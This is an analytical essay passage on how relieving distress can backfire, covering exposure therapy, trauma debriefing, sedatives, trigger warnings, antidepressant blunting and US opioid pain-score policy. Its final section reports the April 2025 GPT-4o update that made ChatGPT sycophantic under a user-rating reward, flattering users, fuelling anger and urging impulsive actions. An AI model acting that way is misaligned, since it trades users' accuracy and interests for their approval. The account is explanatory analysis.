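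Still, hardly any experiments have removed one component of CBT at a time, according to Dunning and colleagues, so it isn't yet certain that exposure is the active ingredient. And although relaxation works less well than exposure, that doesn't mean it is harmful. Supportive therapy, in which the therapist mainly listens and sympathizes, brings meaningful improvement to about half of anxious children. Dunning and colleagues raise the theoretical risk that a therapist who only sympathizes might confirm a child's belief that she can't talk to classmates, but they doubt that this happens in most cases. Researchers have seldom looked for harm, though. In one review of 132 psychotherapy studies, only 28 had assessed it systematically, and just one of those concerned childhood anxiety.

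### Safety behaviours that do little harm

The evidence is mixed on whether patients must give up every safety behaviour on the first day, as they would have to if relief always prevented learning.

*Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* describes a study by Hedtke and colleagues, who watched videos of exposure sessions with children aged 7 to 13. Children who checked for exits, carried hand sanitizer or kept asking for reassurance improved less, and the difference was moderate. But the most frightened children may both ask for more reassurance and recover more slowly, even if reassurance does not slow recovery.

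Van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022), in *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, ran experiments that gave some participants the chance to protect themselves from a harmless signal. They concluded that doing so can preserve or even increase the belief that the signal is dangerous. The experiments test this mechanism well, but the first involved only 68 students, and a laboratory signal is much less frightening than what people with phobias fear.

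By contrast, *Safety behaviour* reviews experiments in which safety equipment or an opportunity to escape helped reduce fear, and argues that careful use of such aids can help early in treatment. Someone terrified of spiders may refuse to go near one without thick gloves. With the gloves on, she can still learn that the spider doesn't leap at her face.

In *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety* (2016), Blakey and Abramowitz reviewed the research and concluded that safety behaviours generally interfere with exposure, so therapists should phase them out. Blakey and colleagues then ran a randomized trial, published in 2019. Psychology Tools' *Safety-Seeking Behaviors / Safety Behaviors* quotes them as saying that therapists may not need to worry if a patient won't give up a safety behaviour immediately, as long as she confronts the feared situation for long enough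 to test what she expects to happen and understands that she should drop the behaviour as soon as she is willing.

The same act can therefore help one person and hold back another. Dunning and colleagues describe a child who listens to music when anxious about schoolwork. If he takes a short break to calm down and then returns to a hard problem, the music helps him do the work. But if he spends the evening looking for new songs, or comes to believe that he can study only while distracted, the music has become a way of avoiding the work, even though his mood might be just as good.

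### One session of debriefing after trauma

In the 1980s and 1990s, many organizations offered a single session of psychological debriefing to anyone who had been through a traumatic event. Usually within a few days of the event, people described what had happened and how they felt, and the session leader explained that such reactions were normal. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* attributes the method's popularity partly to how sensible it seems to help people process a shock quickly.

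Cochrane's *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* reviewed 15 randomized trials of single-session debriefing, most of poor quality. Debriefing did not reduce the severity of PTSD at one to four months. At 6 to 13 months, debriefed people had symptoms 0.26 standard deviations worse than people who were not debriefed (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.50). In one trial, debriefed people had about two and a half times the odds of PTSD at one year. Cochrane recommended ending compulsory debriefing.

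The suspicion of harm rests mainly on two trials. *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues, 1997) recruited 133 burned adults and interviewed 110 of them again after 13 months. At that point, 26% of those who had been debriefed had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. Bisson's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma* (2000), gives more detail on the 103 patients who completed every stage. In the table, trauma symptoms are scores on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 75.

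| | Debriefed (57 patients) | Not debriefed (46 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma symptoms at the start | 16.3 | 15.4 |
| Trauma symptoms after 3 months | 20.4 | 16.2 |
| Trauma symptoms after 13 months | 19.5 | 9.6 |
| Average share of the body burned | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| Someone else injured in the same event | 25% | 4% |

The differences in the lower rows, rather than debriefing, may explain the alarming results in the upper rows. By chance, the debriefed patients had larger burns and had been in worse accidents. After Bisson adjusted for burn size and initial symptoms, debriefing no longer had a clear link with symptoms at 13 months (p = 0.30).

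The other trial, *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, randomly assigned 106 patients in an Oxford hospital to an hour's debriefing or none. Three years later, researchers reached 61 of them. The debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more trouble with work and friends. Among patients who had been highly distressed at the start, those who had no debriefing recovered, while those who had it still had symptoms after three years. But this comparison involved only 17 people, and the debriefed ones had more serious injuries. Adjusting statistically for injuries weakened most of the differences without removing them. The debriefed patients also recovered less well physically, which debriefing could hardly have caused, so it is more likely that injuries explain some of the remaining differences.

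A later trial gives some support to the idea that debriefing is worst for the most distressed. *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* (2006) reports on 236 adults who received a session for expressing emotion, a session of education, or nothing. Symptoms fell in all three groups, with no significant difference between them over six months. But among people who were very tense and jumpy at the start, those who had the emotional session had more PTSD symptoms at six weeks than those who had nothing. Asking someone in that state to go over the event again may interrupt a recovery that would have happened anyway.

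Defenders of debriefing reply that these trials did not test it as intended. Its inventor designed it for teams of emergency workers, in sessions of one to three hours with trained leaders, whereas Bisson's sessions averaged 45 minutes and involved a patient alone or with a relative. In *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, Stileman and Jones (2023) therefore reviewed 21 studies of debriefing after trauma at work, with 3,744 participants in total. In studies that compared people before and after debriefing, symptoms fell by 1.78 standard deviations. In the five randomized trials, the advantage over no debriefing was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most people improve after a trauma with or without help, so an employer who looked only at its own before-and-after scores would think that debriefing worked very well.

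Stileman and Jones did find a small benefit of 0.19 standard deviations for single sessions when they combined the randomized trials with non-randomized comparisons. This was one of several subgroup analyses, and they also found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. On balance, the evidence shows no benefit. Harm to highly distressed people is plausible but unproven, although Bandelow's review still advises strongly against the practice.

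Debriefing is also a poor example of comfort that backfires, because it didn't reliably comfort people. Even so, 52% of the burn patients who gave an opinion called it "definitely useful", though they did no better than the rest. A hospital that judged the service by patients' ratings would have kept it.

Going over a traumatic memory can help in other circumstances. The *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* cite meta-analyses in which several sessions of trauma-focused CBT benefited people who already had PTSD or severe early symptoms. Those patients return to the memory repeatedly and have time to learn that they can tolerate it. A single session may stir up the fear and end before the person can learn this.

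### Sedatives after trauma

Benzodiazepines, such as temazepam and diazepam, are a better test of quick relief because they reduce anxiety within hours. Doctors have often prescribed them to people who are frightened and can't sleep after a trauma. *Hypnotic Medication in the Aftermath of Trauma* (2002) recommended sleeping pills for such patients, after a small pilot in which patients slept better and had milder symptoms a week after stopping the drug. The same researchers then ran a randomized trial. *Can medications prevent PTSD in trauma victims?* (2007) reports that 22 patients took temazepam or a placebo for seven nights, starting about two weeks after the trauma. Six weeks later, 55% of the temazepam group and 27% of the placebo group had PTSD.

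If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent six people and three people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 39% of the time. The trial gives reason to doubt that temazepam prevents PTSD, but it can't establish that the drug causes PTSD.

Larger differences appear in studies without randomization. In 1996, Gelpin and colleagues compared 13 survivors who took benzodiazepines with 13 similar survivors who didn't. Six months later, nine of those who took the drugs had PTSD, compared with two of those who didn't. *Benzodiazepines Not Recommended for Patients with PTSD or Recent Trauma*, by Guina and colleagues, puts the risk of PTSD at two to five times higher in groups that received the drugs. However, doctors are more likely to sedate patients in the worst state, who are also the most likely to develop PTSD. Matching people on their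 symptoms reduces this problem but can't rule out unmeasured differences.

Drugs that dampen fear could plausibly do harm by also interfering with the learning that normally makes it fade. After a car accident, for example, a person normally hears brakes squeal hundreds of times without being hurt, and her fear of the sound fades. *From Bench to Bedside*, a recent review, calls benzodiazepines ineffective at preventing PTSD and a potential risk factor for it. That they are ineffective is the safer conclusion, and it is reason enough not to use them to prevent PTSD, since they also carry a risk of dependence.

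Other drugs that should calm people after a trauma, including propranolol, which slows a racing heart, have also failed to prevent PTSD. Bandelow reports one exception, hydrocortisone, which had beneficial effects in three studies. Hydrocortisone is the medical name for cortisol, so the most promising preventive drug is a hormone that researchers often measure as a sign of stress. However, a Cochrane review found too little evidence to recommend any drug for preventing PTSD.

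### Trigger warnings

A trigger warning tells people that a text or film may remind them of a bad experience. Supporters hope it lets people prepare or stay away, and critics fear it encourages avoidance. In *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 44% thought it would help them understand it.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) found that warnings made no difference to how upset people were by the material or how much they learned from it, but reliably made them more uneasy beforehand. The results on avoidance were mixed, with some signs that a warning made people more likely to look at the material. A separate set of six experiments by Sanson and colleagues, summarized in *The use of trigger warnings on social media*, found that warnings were neither meaningfully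 helpful nor harmful.

*Trigger warnings*, The Mental Elf's commentary on the meta-analysis, notes that most of the 12 included studies measured people's reactions immediately after a single session. The studies therefore can't show whether years of warnings make people more fearful, which is critics' main worry. Most samples included trauma survivors, so it isn't fair to object that researchers tested only people with nothing to be triggered by.

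Warnings showed no benefit and briefly increased unease, but they may have other merits. According to the commentary, young people have said they want warnings on posts about self-harm. Someone may reasonably want to choose when to read about a subject even if the choice doesn't make her calmer.

### Treatments that lower distress and help later

Many treatments lower distress without causing such harm, and psychotherapy for depression is one of the best studied. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* analysed the published trials in many ways to see how much the result depended on researchers' choices. The average benefit was 0.66 standard deviations compared with a waiting list and 0.52 compared with usual care. The benefit varied considerably between analyses, but both averages were clearly above zero. Patients in therapy usually work on their problems as well as their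 mood. For example, a depressed man who starts seeing friends again feels better partly because his life has improved.

On average, antidepressants also do modestly better than placebo in trials for depression. For PTSD, Bandelow's review recommends selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most common type of antidepressant, as a first choice alongside therapy. In PTSD trials lasting 24 to 52 weeks, the benefits of two SSRIs, fluoxetine and sertraline, persisted. The results also indicated that patients should continue treatment for at least a year to reduce the risk of relapse.

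If patients relapse when they stop taking the drugs, the drugs may be suppressing symptoms without removing their cause. This isn't a reason to avoid them, because a person who can sleep, work and look after her children for a year has gained a great deal, even if her condition would return without the tablets. She may also use that year to change things that were keeping her ill.

Escitalopram, another SSRI, did not prevent PTSD when doctors gave it to trauma survivors as a precaution. According to Bandelow, only 3 to 4% of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop chronic PTSD. Treating only those who are already ill helps people with symptoms to relieve and spares the large majority the costs and side effects.

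Pain relief after an operation is an even clearer case. The surgeon knows why the patient hurts, so the pain provides little new information, although new or worsening pain still needs attention. The patient would learn nothing useful from suffering, and severe pain makes it hard to cough, breathe deeply and get out of bed, all of which help recovery.

Relieving severe pain may also protect people psychologically. *Early Interventions to Prevent Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in Youth* describes three studies of opioids in young people with burns or other injuries. In one, morphine reduced trauma symptoms, especially tension and jumpiness. In another, PTSD symptoms fell more in patients who received higher doses. The third did not find that opioids explained the link between pain and later trauma symptoms. The evidence is limited, and doctors may have chosen doses for reasons that also affected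 recovery. But it doesn't support the idea that enduring pain makes young patients tougher. Opioids have serious risks that call for careful dosing, but those risks don't justify leaving people in agony.

### When the good feelings go too

Some people who take antidepressants say they no longer feel much of anything. They cry less, but they also feel little when they hear music or their children's jokes. Doctors call this emotional blunting, and a questionnaire that measures only distress would record it as an improvement. Watson and colleagues found that positive and negative affect are largely separate, so a fall in one gives little information about the other.

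*Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, a 2026 review, puts the usual estimates of how many patients experience blunting at between 40% and just over 60%. In one survey of 1,829 antidepressant users, about 60% reported it, as did 71% of the 953 people in a later international survey. These numbers are probably too high. People who feel that a drug has changed them have more reason to answer a survey about it, and few studies have followed patients from before treatment.

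It is also hard to tell how much of the blunting comes from the drug, because depression itself can make people feel numb. *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* describes a study of 669 patients on antidepressants in which those with more severe depressive symptoms also reported more blunting. The drugs alone don't obviously explain this. *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* cites another study in which nearly three-quarters of patients in the acute phase of depression reported severe blunting, compared with a quarter of those in remission, so many patients seem to recover their feelings as they get better.

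Even so, a trial in healthy volunteers provides evidence that the drugs play a part. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, people without depression took escitalopram or a placebo and then did tasks in which they learned from rewards and penalties. According to *SSRIs*, 32 people took the drug and 34 took the placebo, for more than 21 days. The escitalopram group's choices depended less on which options had paid off before, though their rate of learning from rewards and penalties did not change. Leftover depression can't explain the difference, since nobody in the study was depressed. But the tasks measured choices, and caring slightly less about points in a game is much less severe than feeling nothing at a daughter's wedding.

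Blunting can reduce the benefits of treatment, and it can undo them if it leads patients to stop their antidepressant, since they may become depressed again. In the study that compared patients in the acute phase with those in remission, 45% believed that their antidepressant was harming their emotional life, and over a third had stopped taking it or were considering stopping. For many patients, relief from severe depression is still worth some loss of feeling. A doctor can adjust the dose or try another drug, but only if she asks about enjoyment as well as sadness.

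### Cause, learning and feeling

How relief affects someone's later life depends largely on what else the treatment changes. Therapy for depression can remove a cause of further distress, because low mood tends to prolong itself. Repeated washing keeps the new mother from learning that her baby is safe. Morphine mostly dulls a feeling, which is kind to a patient whose burns are already being treated and has few hidden harms.

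Dulling a feeling becomes risky when the feeling would have led to something useful. A sedative before a single brain scan has almost no downside for a nervous patient, because she may never need another. If she takes the same pill before every train journey, she will be calm on each trip but may never find out that she could travel without it. The drug and the relief are identical, so we can't tell the two cases apart from a distress score taken on the day or from the patient's gratitude, which would probably be sincere both times.

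Debriefing doesn't fully fit this explanation, because it neither muted distress nor removed its cause. If it harmed some people, it probably did so by disrupting a recovery already under way. Bandelow estimates that a third of people who develop PTSD recover within six months and another third within two years. Anyone who wants to relieve distress therefore also needs to know what would happen if they did nothing, and a trial with an untreated group is the best way to find out.

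A trial of relieving distress at once should follow people after the treatment ends, when the distress may return and anything they failed to learn from it would begin to matter. It should also record what they do and enjoy. Few trials have done all of this. Most trials of psychological treatment for PTSD last only 8 to 24 weeks, which is long enough to detect relief but too short to show how people live in the years afterward.

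## Hospital pain scores and a chatbot trained on user ratings

Hospital systems and technology companies that act on a score usually change things for everyone at once, which makes the effects much harder to work out than in a clinical trial. In the 1990s, US hospitals began routinely recording patients' pain as a number, and the government later based part of hospitals' payments on how well patients said staff had controlled their pain. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

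### Why hospitals began to count pain

For much of the twentieth century, American doctors were wary of opioids, painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone. *At a Crossroads* (Dhillon, Feulner and colleagues, 2024) traces this caution to a 1914 law that federal agents used to prosecute doctors who supplied opioids to people with addictions. Doctors became reluctant to prescribe opioids even for genuine pain, and often attributed unexplained pain to delusion or faking. By the 1980s and 1990s, critics were asking why patients with cancer could have opioids when people with other kinds of lasting pain could not.

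They had a strong case. Uncontrolled pain after surgery raises the risk of blood clots, pneumonia and poor wound healing, according to *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* (Hyland, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2021). It also keeps people in hospital longer and can become chronic.

In the mid-1990s James Campbell, president of the American Pain Society, proposed that hospitals treat pain as a "fifth vital sign". Nurses already recorded temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure at regular intervals, and recording pain the same way would make it harder to overlook. But no instrument measures pain the way a thermometer measures temperature. *Pain as the fifth vital sign* (Pozza, Azevedo and Castro Lopes, 2021) explains that the idea required staff to accept what patients reported and act on it.

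The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, made pain a national priority in 1998. Its strategy required routine screening and prompt treatment, according to *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis* (Bennett, Guarino and colleagues, 2022). The Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits US hospitals, announced its own pain standards in 2000, and they took effect in 2001. They included the sentence "Pain is assessed in all patients."

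Pozza and colleagues cite several studies in which fewer patients reported moderate or severe pain after hospitals properly introduced routine pain measurement. Another study, from a single clinic, found that routine measurement did not improve the quality of pain care.

### How a rating became a target

A score puts little pressure on a hospital until someone compares it with other hospitals' scores. *Improve satisfaction through better pain control* describes how Bay Area Medical Center compared itself with 15 other hospitals and found that it was well below average. The hospital trained its doctors and nurses and rewrote its charts. Nurses began asking patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 instead of asking, "How is your pain?" The hospital rose above the average in almost every area. Patients may well have benefited, since the training drew on a study in which nurses consistently underestimated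 pain, but the hospital now also had a reason to protect its ranking.

Inspections added to the pressure. David Baker, a senior official at the Joint Commission, defended its pain standards in 2016. In *The Joint Commission Pain Standards*, he lists three common misconceptions about them: that they required hospitals to use opioids, that they required hospitals to bring pain down to zero, and that staff had to choose treatment by a formula based on the pain score. His defence of the wording is fair, but these misconceptions suggest that many people in hospitals thought the standards demanded more than they did.

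Later, under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began to base a small part of hospitals' payments on their performance. It measured performance partly through a national patient survey, which asked how often staff had controlled the patient's pain well and how often they had done everything they could to help. A hospital's pain score was the percentage of patients who said their pain was "always" well controlled. An answer of "usually" did not count towards this score, so hospitals had a reason to aim for complete control.

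The sums tied to pain scores were small. *Inpatient hospital pain management* reports that the programme put 2% of payments at risk, that the survey made up 30% of the assessment, and that pain was one of the survey's ten subjects. If all ten counted equally, a hospital receiving $100 million from Medicare would have had $2 million at stake in the whole programme, $600,000 on the survey and about $60,000 on pain.

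Many doctors still felt pressure. Time's *The Obamacare Quirk That Is Fueling the Opioid Epidemic* cites a 2014 survey in which over 48% of doctors said they had prescribed opioids inappropriately because of questions about patient satisfaction. One of them wrote that people seeking drugs knew about the scores and threatened to complain to get what they wanted. The Washington Examiner's *Obamacare program may be linked to ER opioid prescriptions* quotes two senators' account of a low-scoring hospital that offered "goody bags" of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller, to patients leaving its emergency room.

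The ratings on the chart and the answers on the survey measured distress differently. Staff used the ratings to decide on treatment within hours, while patients looked back on their whole stay to answer the survey. Neither measure recorded whether a patient was still taking the tablets three months later.

### Prescribing, dependence and overdose

Opioid prescribing and overdose deaths both rose steeply in these years. Dhillon and colleagues put opioid overdose deaths at 2.9 per 100,000 people in 1999 and 6.8 in 2010. Among veterans who used the Veterans Health Administration's services, deaths from non-synthetic opioids roughly doubled between 2001 and 2009. That increase is not clearly worse than the national trend, so it doesn't show that the administration's early adoption of pain scores did extra harm.

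Soon after the Joint Commission's standards came into force, Smetzer reported that harmful reactions to opioids had increased, and drew attention to patients who received the drugs without adequate monitoring. Opioids slow breathing, and too large a dose can stop it. A heavily sedated patient may report no pain while she is in danger, and a nurse who looked only at the pain score would think the treatment had worked.

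The larger harm came after patients went home. Hyland and colleagues report that 6 to 10% of surgical patients who hadn't been taking opioids before surgery become persistent users, meaning they still take them at least 90 days later. They also report that one in four chronic users may develop an opioid use disorder, in which people keep taking the drugs despite serious harm to their lives. If patients who start after surgery resemble other chronic users, 1,000 such operations would lead to 60 to 100 persistent users, 15 to 25 of whom would develop the disorder. The other 900 or more patients would have had pain relief without becoming persistent users, and most would have had good reason to be grateful.

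Unused pills also put people other than the patient at risk. Patients do not use 42 to 71% of the opioid pills they receive after surgery, and two-thirds of people who take prescription opioids for non-medical reasons get them from a friend or relative. A patient satisfaction survey would not measure harm to someone else who took the leftover pills.

The harm of addiction comes from the drug that provides the relief, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four routes by which lowering distress can lower welfare. The patient's report of relief is usually true, and the harm isn't mainly a lost warning, a lost chance to practise or a lost activity. The mistake is closer to using too short a time horizon, because a pain rating covers the next few hours and dependence takes longer to develop. Long-term use can also make people more sensitive to pain, so the treatment may eventually increase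 the pain it was meant to reduce.

### How much blame do the scores deserve?

Baker's main defence of the standards is that prescribing had been rising for ten years before they appeared. The American College of Surgeons (2019) reports 76 million prescriptions in 1991 and 97 million in 1997. Baker adds that any acceleration came around 1997 or 1998. This timing makes it very unlikely that the standards started the trend. It is weaker evidence about the role of the fifth-vital-sign campaign, which was under way by then, and it can't show how quickly prescribing would have grown after 2001 without the standards.

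There is even less reason to blame the payment rule for starting the opioid crisis. Congress passed it in 2010, when the rate of opioid deaths was already more than double the 1999 rate. The rule may have added to inappropriate prescribing later, but it can't explain the first decade of the crisis.

Drug companies are the obvious alternative cause. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, in 1996. Dhillon and colleagues describe how the company paid for doctors to attend conferences, used detailed data on their prescribing to influence them, gave its sales staff large bonuses and systematically misrepresented the risk of addiction. A doctor who believed that patients in pain rarely became addicted would have seen little reason not to prescribe the drug in response to a high pain score.

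The marketing and the scores were linked causes. Bennett and colleagues report that companies used the fifth-vital-sign idea to justify selling opioids aggressively. The companies also aimed their marketing at veterans, and a 2009 book for returning soldiers presented opioids as something that people in pain deserved. In a critical article, *The Joint Commission deserves some blame for the opioid crisis*, the doctor Skeptical Scalpel (2016) points out that the Commission worked in 2001 with a council that the drug industry supported. The scores put pressure on doctors to treat pain, and the companies promoted opioids as the treatment. It is hard to say how much effect either would have had alone.

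Some of the best-known evidence against blaming the survey for opioid prescribing comes from Michigan. AJMC's *HCAHPS pain scores not associated with opioid prescribing after surgery* describes a study that ranked hospitals by the amount of opioids their surgical patients collected in the 30 days after discharge. The nine hospitals that prescribed least averaged less than the equivalent of 356 mg of oral morphine per patient, and the nine that prescribed most averaged more than 465 mg. In the low-prescribing hospitals, 69.5% of patients said their pain was always well controlled, compared with 69.1% in the high-prescribing ones. The study covered about 31,000 patients in 47 hospitals, according to Gregory's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*.

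Hospitals that sent patients home with more opioids did not get better scores. A surgeon who prescribed extra pills to please patients was probably wasting her effort and putting them at risk. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, found that patient satisfaction scores also did not change when their own hospital cut opioid prescriptions after a type of keyhole hip surgery. That study included only 25 patients treated after the change, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop.

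This evidence doesn't settle whether the survey encouraged overprescribing. If doctors believed that patients gave lower scores to hospitals that prescribed fewer opioids, the survey could have led them to prescribe more, even though doing so didn't raise their scores. The Michigan study also compared pills that patients collected after discharge with answers about their time in hospital, and those pills could hardly have affected pain that patients had already felt. A direct test would compare prescribing at similar hospitals with and without the payment rule.

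Doctors' own accounts support the idea that they felt pressure. For *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* (2020), Mazurenko, Andraka-Christou and colleagues interviewed 23 doctors and nurses in one Midwestern hospital system. All but two thought hospitals were contributing to the epidemic, and several blamed the payment rule and the Joint Commission. But the researchers asked them directly whether hospitals were contributing, which may have encouraged them to agree, and people who have prescribed too freely have a motive to blame a rule.

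One doctor in these interviews described pressure from a different measure. Hospitals wanted to avoid patients returning within 30 days, so he and his colleagues tended to prescribe a 30-day supply of opioids. If a patient came back after running out, the visit would no longer count against the hospital. This is a clearer example of Goodhart's law than most of the stories about satisfaction scores, though the measure didn't track how patients felt.

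Evidence from Portugal suggests that recording pain does not by itself cause an opioid epidemic. Portugal made pain a compulsory fifth vital sign in 2003, and Pozza and colleagues note that nobody has reported opioid overuse there. When they surveyed hospitals six years later, about 90% of those that replied had a place on the chart for pain, but only about a fifth recorded it in every department. Portugal therefore had a looser version of the policy in practice, and it differs from the United States in many other ways.

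A British trial gives stronger evidence because it assigned cancer centres at random. Ten centres used a structured pain assessment and nine continued with their usual care. Staff in the ten centres asked patients how bad their worst pain was, identified the kind of pain, followed the matching treatment guide, and then checked again for pain and side effects. Diernberger, Clausen and colleagues (2023) report in *Cancer pain assessment and management* that patients in these ten centres had better pain relief without more opioid side effects.

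The patients in those centres also seem to have taken fewer opioids. Opioids cost an average of £17.90 per patient, compared with £25.80 under usual care, though the researchers had not planned this comparison and cost is an imperfect measure of dose. Staff made more use of alternatives, giving 21 patients an injection to block a nerve, compared with 4 in the slightly smaller usual-care group. The trial judged its success by a rating from 0 to 10, the same kind of number that people blame for the American crisis. The outcome seems to have differed because staff used the rating to start an investigation.

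The evidence makes it likely that pain scores contributed to overprescribing, mostly by giving official support to a treatment that companies were selling dishonestly. The payment rule was probably a minor cause. Even so, hospitals should not have gone on ignoring pain.

### Retreat from the scores

The Joint Commission began to have doubts long before public pressure grew. In 2002 it described the unintended consequences of treating pain as a vital sign, and in 2009 it dropped the requirement to assess every patient's pain, except in behavioural health care. The American Hospital Association (2016) reported that a group of doctors, state health officials and consumer advocates wrote to the Commission on 13 April 2016, asking it to re-examine the standards. Baker published his defence five days later.

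The Joint Commission's *Pain assessment and management standards for hospitals* (2017) set out revised rules that took effect in January 2018. Hospitals must still screen patients for pain on admission and either treat it or refer them elsewhere. But the Commission now describes numerical scales alone as "inadequate" for monitoring pain, and asks staff to record what patients can do. After major abdominal surgery, the goal might be to take a breath without excessive pain, and a few days later to walk to the bathroom. Hospitals must also offer some treatments other than drugs and monitor patients at high risk from opioids.

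The same group of doctors and officials had asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, to remove the pain questions from the survey. *CMS proposes eliminating pain management from HCAHPS payment score*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the US health department's view in July 2016 that the questions had "a very limited connection" to payment. CMS (2016) nevertheless took a first step that November by taking them out of the payment formula. It said it had no empirical evidence that the questions affected prescribing, but wanted to remove any financial pressure clinicians might feel.

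CMS also changed the questions. According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' group, the new version asked how often staff had talked with patients about their pain and how to treat it. Scores on these questions should have been harder to raise by prescribing, since a nurse can discuss pain without giving a pill. But CMS decided that these questions might also lead staff to prescribe more. In 2018 Congress required their removal, and CMS's *HCAHPS Update Training* (2019) told hospitals to use a survey without them for all patients discharged on or after 1 October 2019.

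Dropping the questions from the payment formula was reasonable even on weak evidence, because hospitals could still see their results. Removing them from the survey had a bigger drawback, because a hospital that neglects its patients' pain is now less likely to find out from the survey. Such neglect is still common. Hyland and colleagues report that fewer than half of surgical patients say they had adequate relief. After two decades of campaigning and heavy prescribing, American hospitals were both overusing opioids and undertreating pain.

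### When prescribing became the number to cut

Around 2015, governments and health systems began to restrict opioid prescribing. They issued stricter guidelines, set up databases to catch people who collected opioids from several doctors, and prosecuted suppliers. Some patients who had taken opioids for years could no longer get them from their doctors.

Stopping suddenly is dangerous for someone whose body has become dependent on the drugs. Withdrawal causes insomnia, vomiting, diarrhoea and anxiety, and the original pain may return. Bennett and colleagues report that some veterans turned to heroin or other people's pills to manage their pain and hold off withdrawal. Heroin is more dangerous than a prescribed tablet because users don't know its strength, and from 2013 dealers increasingly mixed in illegally made fentanyl, a far more powerful opioid.

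Dhillon and colleagues note that the prescribing rate fell by about 13% between 2012 and 2015 while deaths kept rising. Opioids killed 21,089 people in 2010 and 47,600 in 2017. The restrictions can't account for all of that increase, because heroin use was already spreading by 2010 and fentanyl would have made the illegal supply deadlier anyway. But people who lost a safe supply were more exposed to the illegal one, so the restrictions probably harmed some of the patients they were supposed to protect.

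Pain News Network's *Medicare Drops Pain Questions in Patient Survey*, from an outlet that speaks for patients, says that the restrictions left many people feeling abandoned. Becker's Hospital Review's *7 things to know about the history of The Joint Commission* reports experts' fears that doctors would go back to undertreating pain. A count of prescriptions can mislead much as a pain score can. A clinic that turns away a patient on a high dose immediately improves its prescribing figures, and it may never learn if she starts buying heroin.

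Opioid doses can be reduced more gently. Hyland and colleagues describe proposals to delay planned surgery for some patients with chronic pain so that they can lower their dose by about 10% a week for 12 weeks, with psychological support. They found limited evidence on how best to do this before surgery. A slow reduction at least gives the doctor time to notice if the patient is getting worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

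On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main language model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) says that users soon noticed the exaggerated flattery.

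OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is brief and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail and describes more serious behaviour. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

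OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

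An invented example shows how this could happen. A user writes that she is going to resign tonight without another job. The chatbot could ask how she will pay her rent, or it could cheer her on. The careful reply gets 8 from the main reward signal and 5 from the signal based on user ratings, while the cheerful reply gets 6 and 8. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the careful reply wins by 7.7 to 6.2. If the two signals have equal weight, the cheerful reply wins by 7 to 6.5. The cheerful reply wins whenever the main signal has less than 60% of the weight.

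Suppose the developers make three changes, each cutting the main signal's share by 12 percentage points. Any one of them would leave it at 78%, and any two at 66%, so the careful reply would still win. All three would reduce it to 54%, and the cheerful reply would win. A company that tested each change separately would find nothing wrong. This matches OpenAI's early assessment that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination.

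The other changes concerned ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the use of more recent data. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. OpenAI doesn't report in either account what happened when it removed the user ratings and left everything else in place. The ratings are a plausible cause, and OpenAI suspects them, but we can't tell from its accounts how much of the change they produced. Laboratory studies that vary only the reward are better suited to that question.

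### A thumbs-down is not a measure of distress

A thumbs-down measures displeasure with an answer, which is only loosely related to distress. A cheerful user may press it because the chatbot got a sum wrong, while a user in despair may give a thumbs-up to a sympathetic reply. The button also gives no information about people who don't press it.

The difference between displeasure with the chatbot and distress matters here because the update seems to have made some people's distress worse. Suppose a man writes to ChatGPT, furious that his sister forgot his birthday. He might give a thumbs-down to a reply suggesting that she was busy, and a thumbs-up to one agreeing that she has never cared about him, even if it left him angrier. Training that reduces displeasure with the chatbot can therefore increase anger at other people. Rewarding the model for lowering users' distress would have been a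 different mistake, because the model might then have told him to forget about his sister.

The GPT-4o episode is therefore only indirect evidence about minimizing distress, though it is probably an example of Goodhart's law in a very popular product.

### Why the tests missed it

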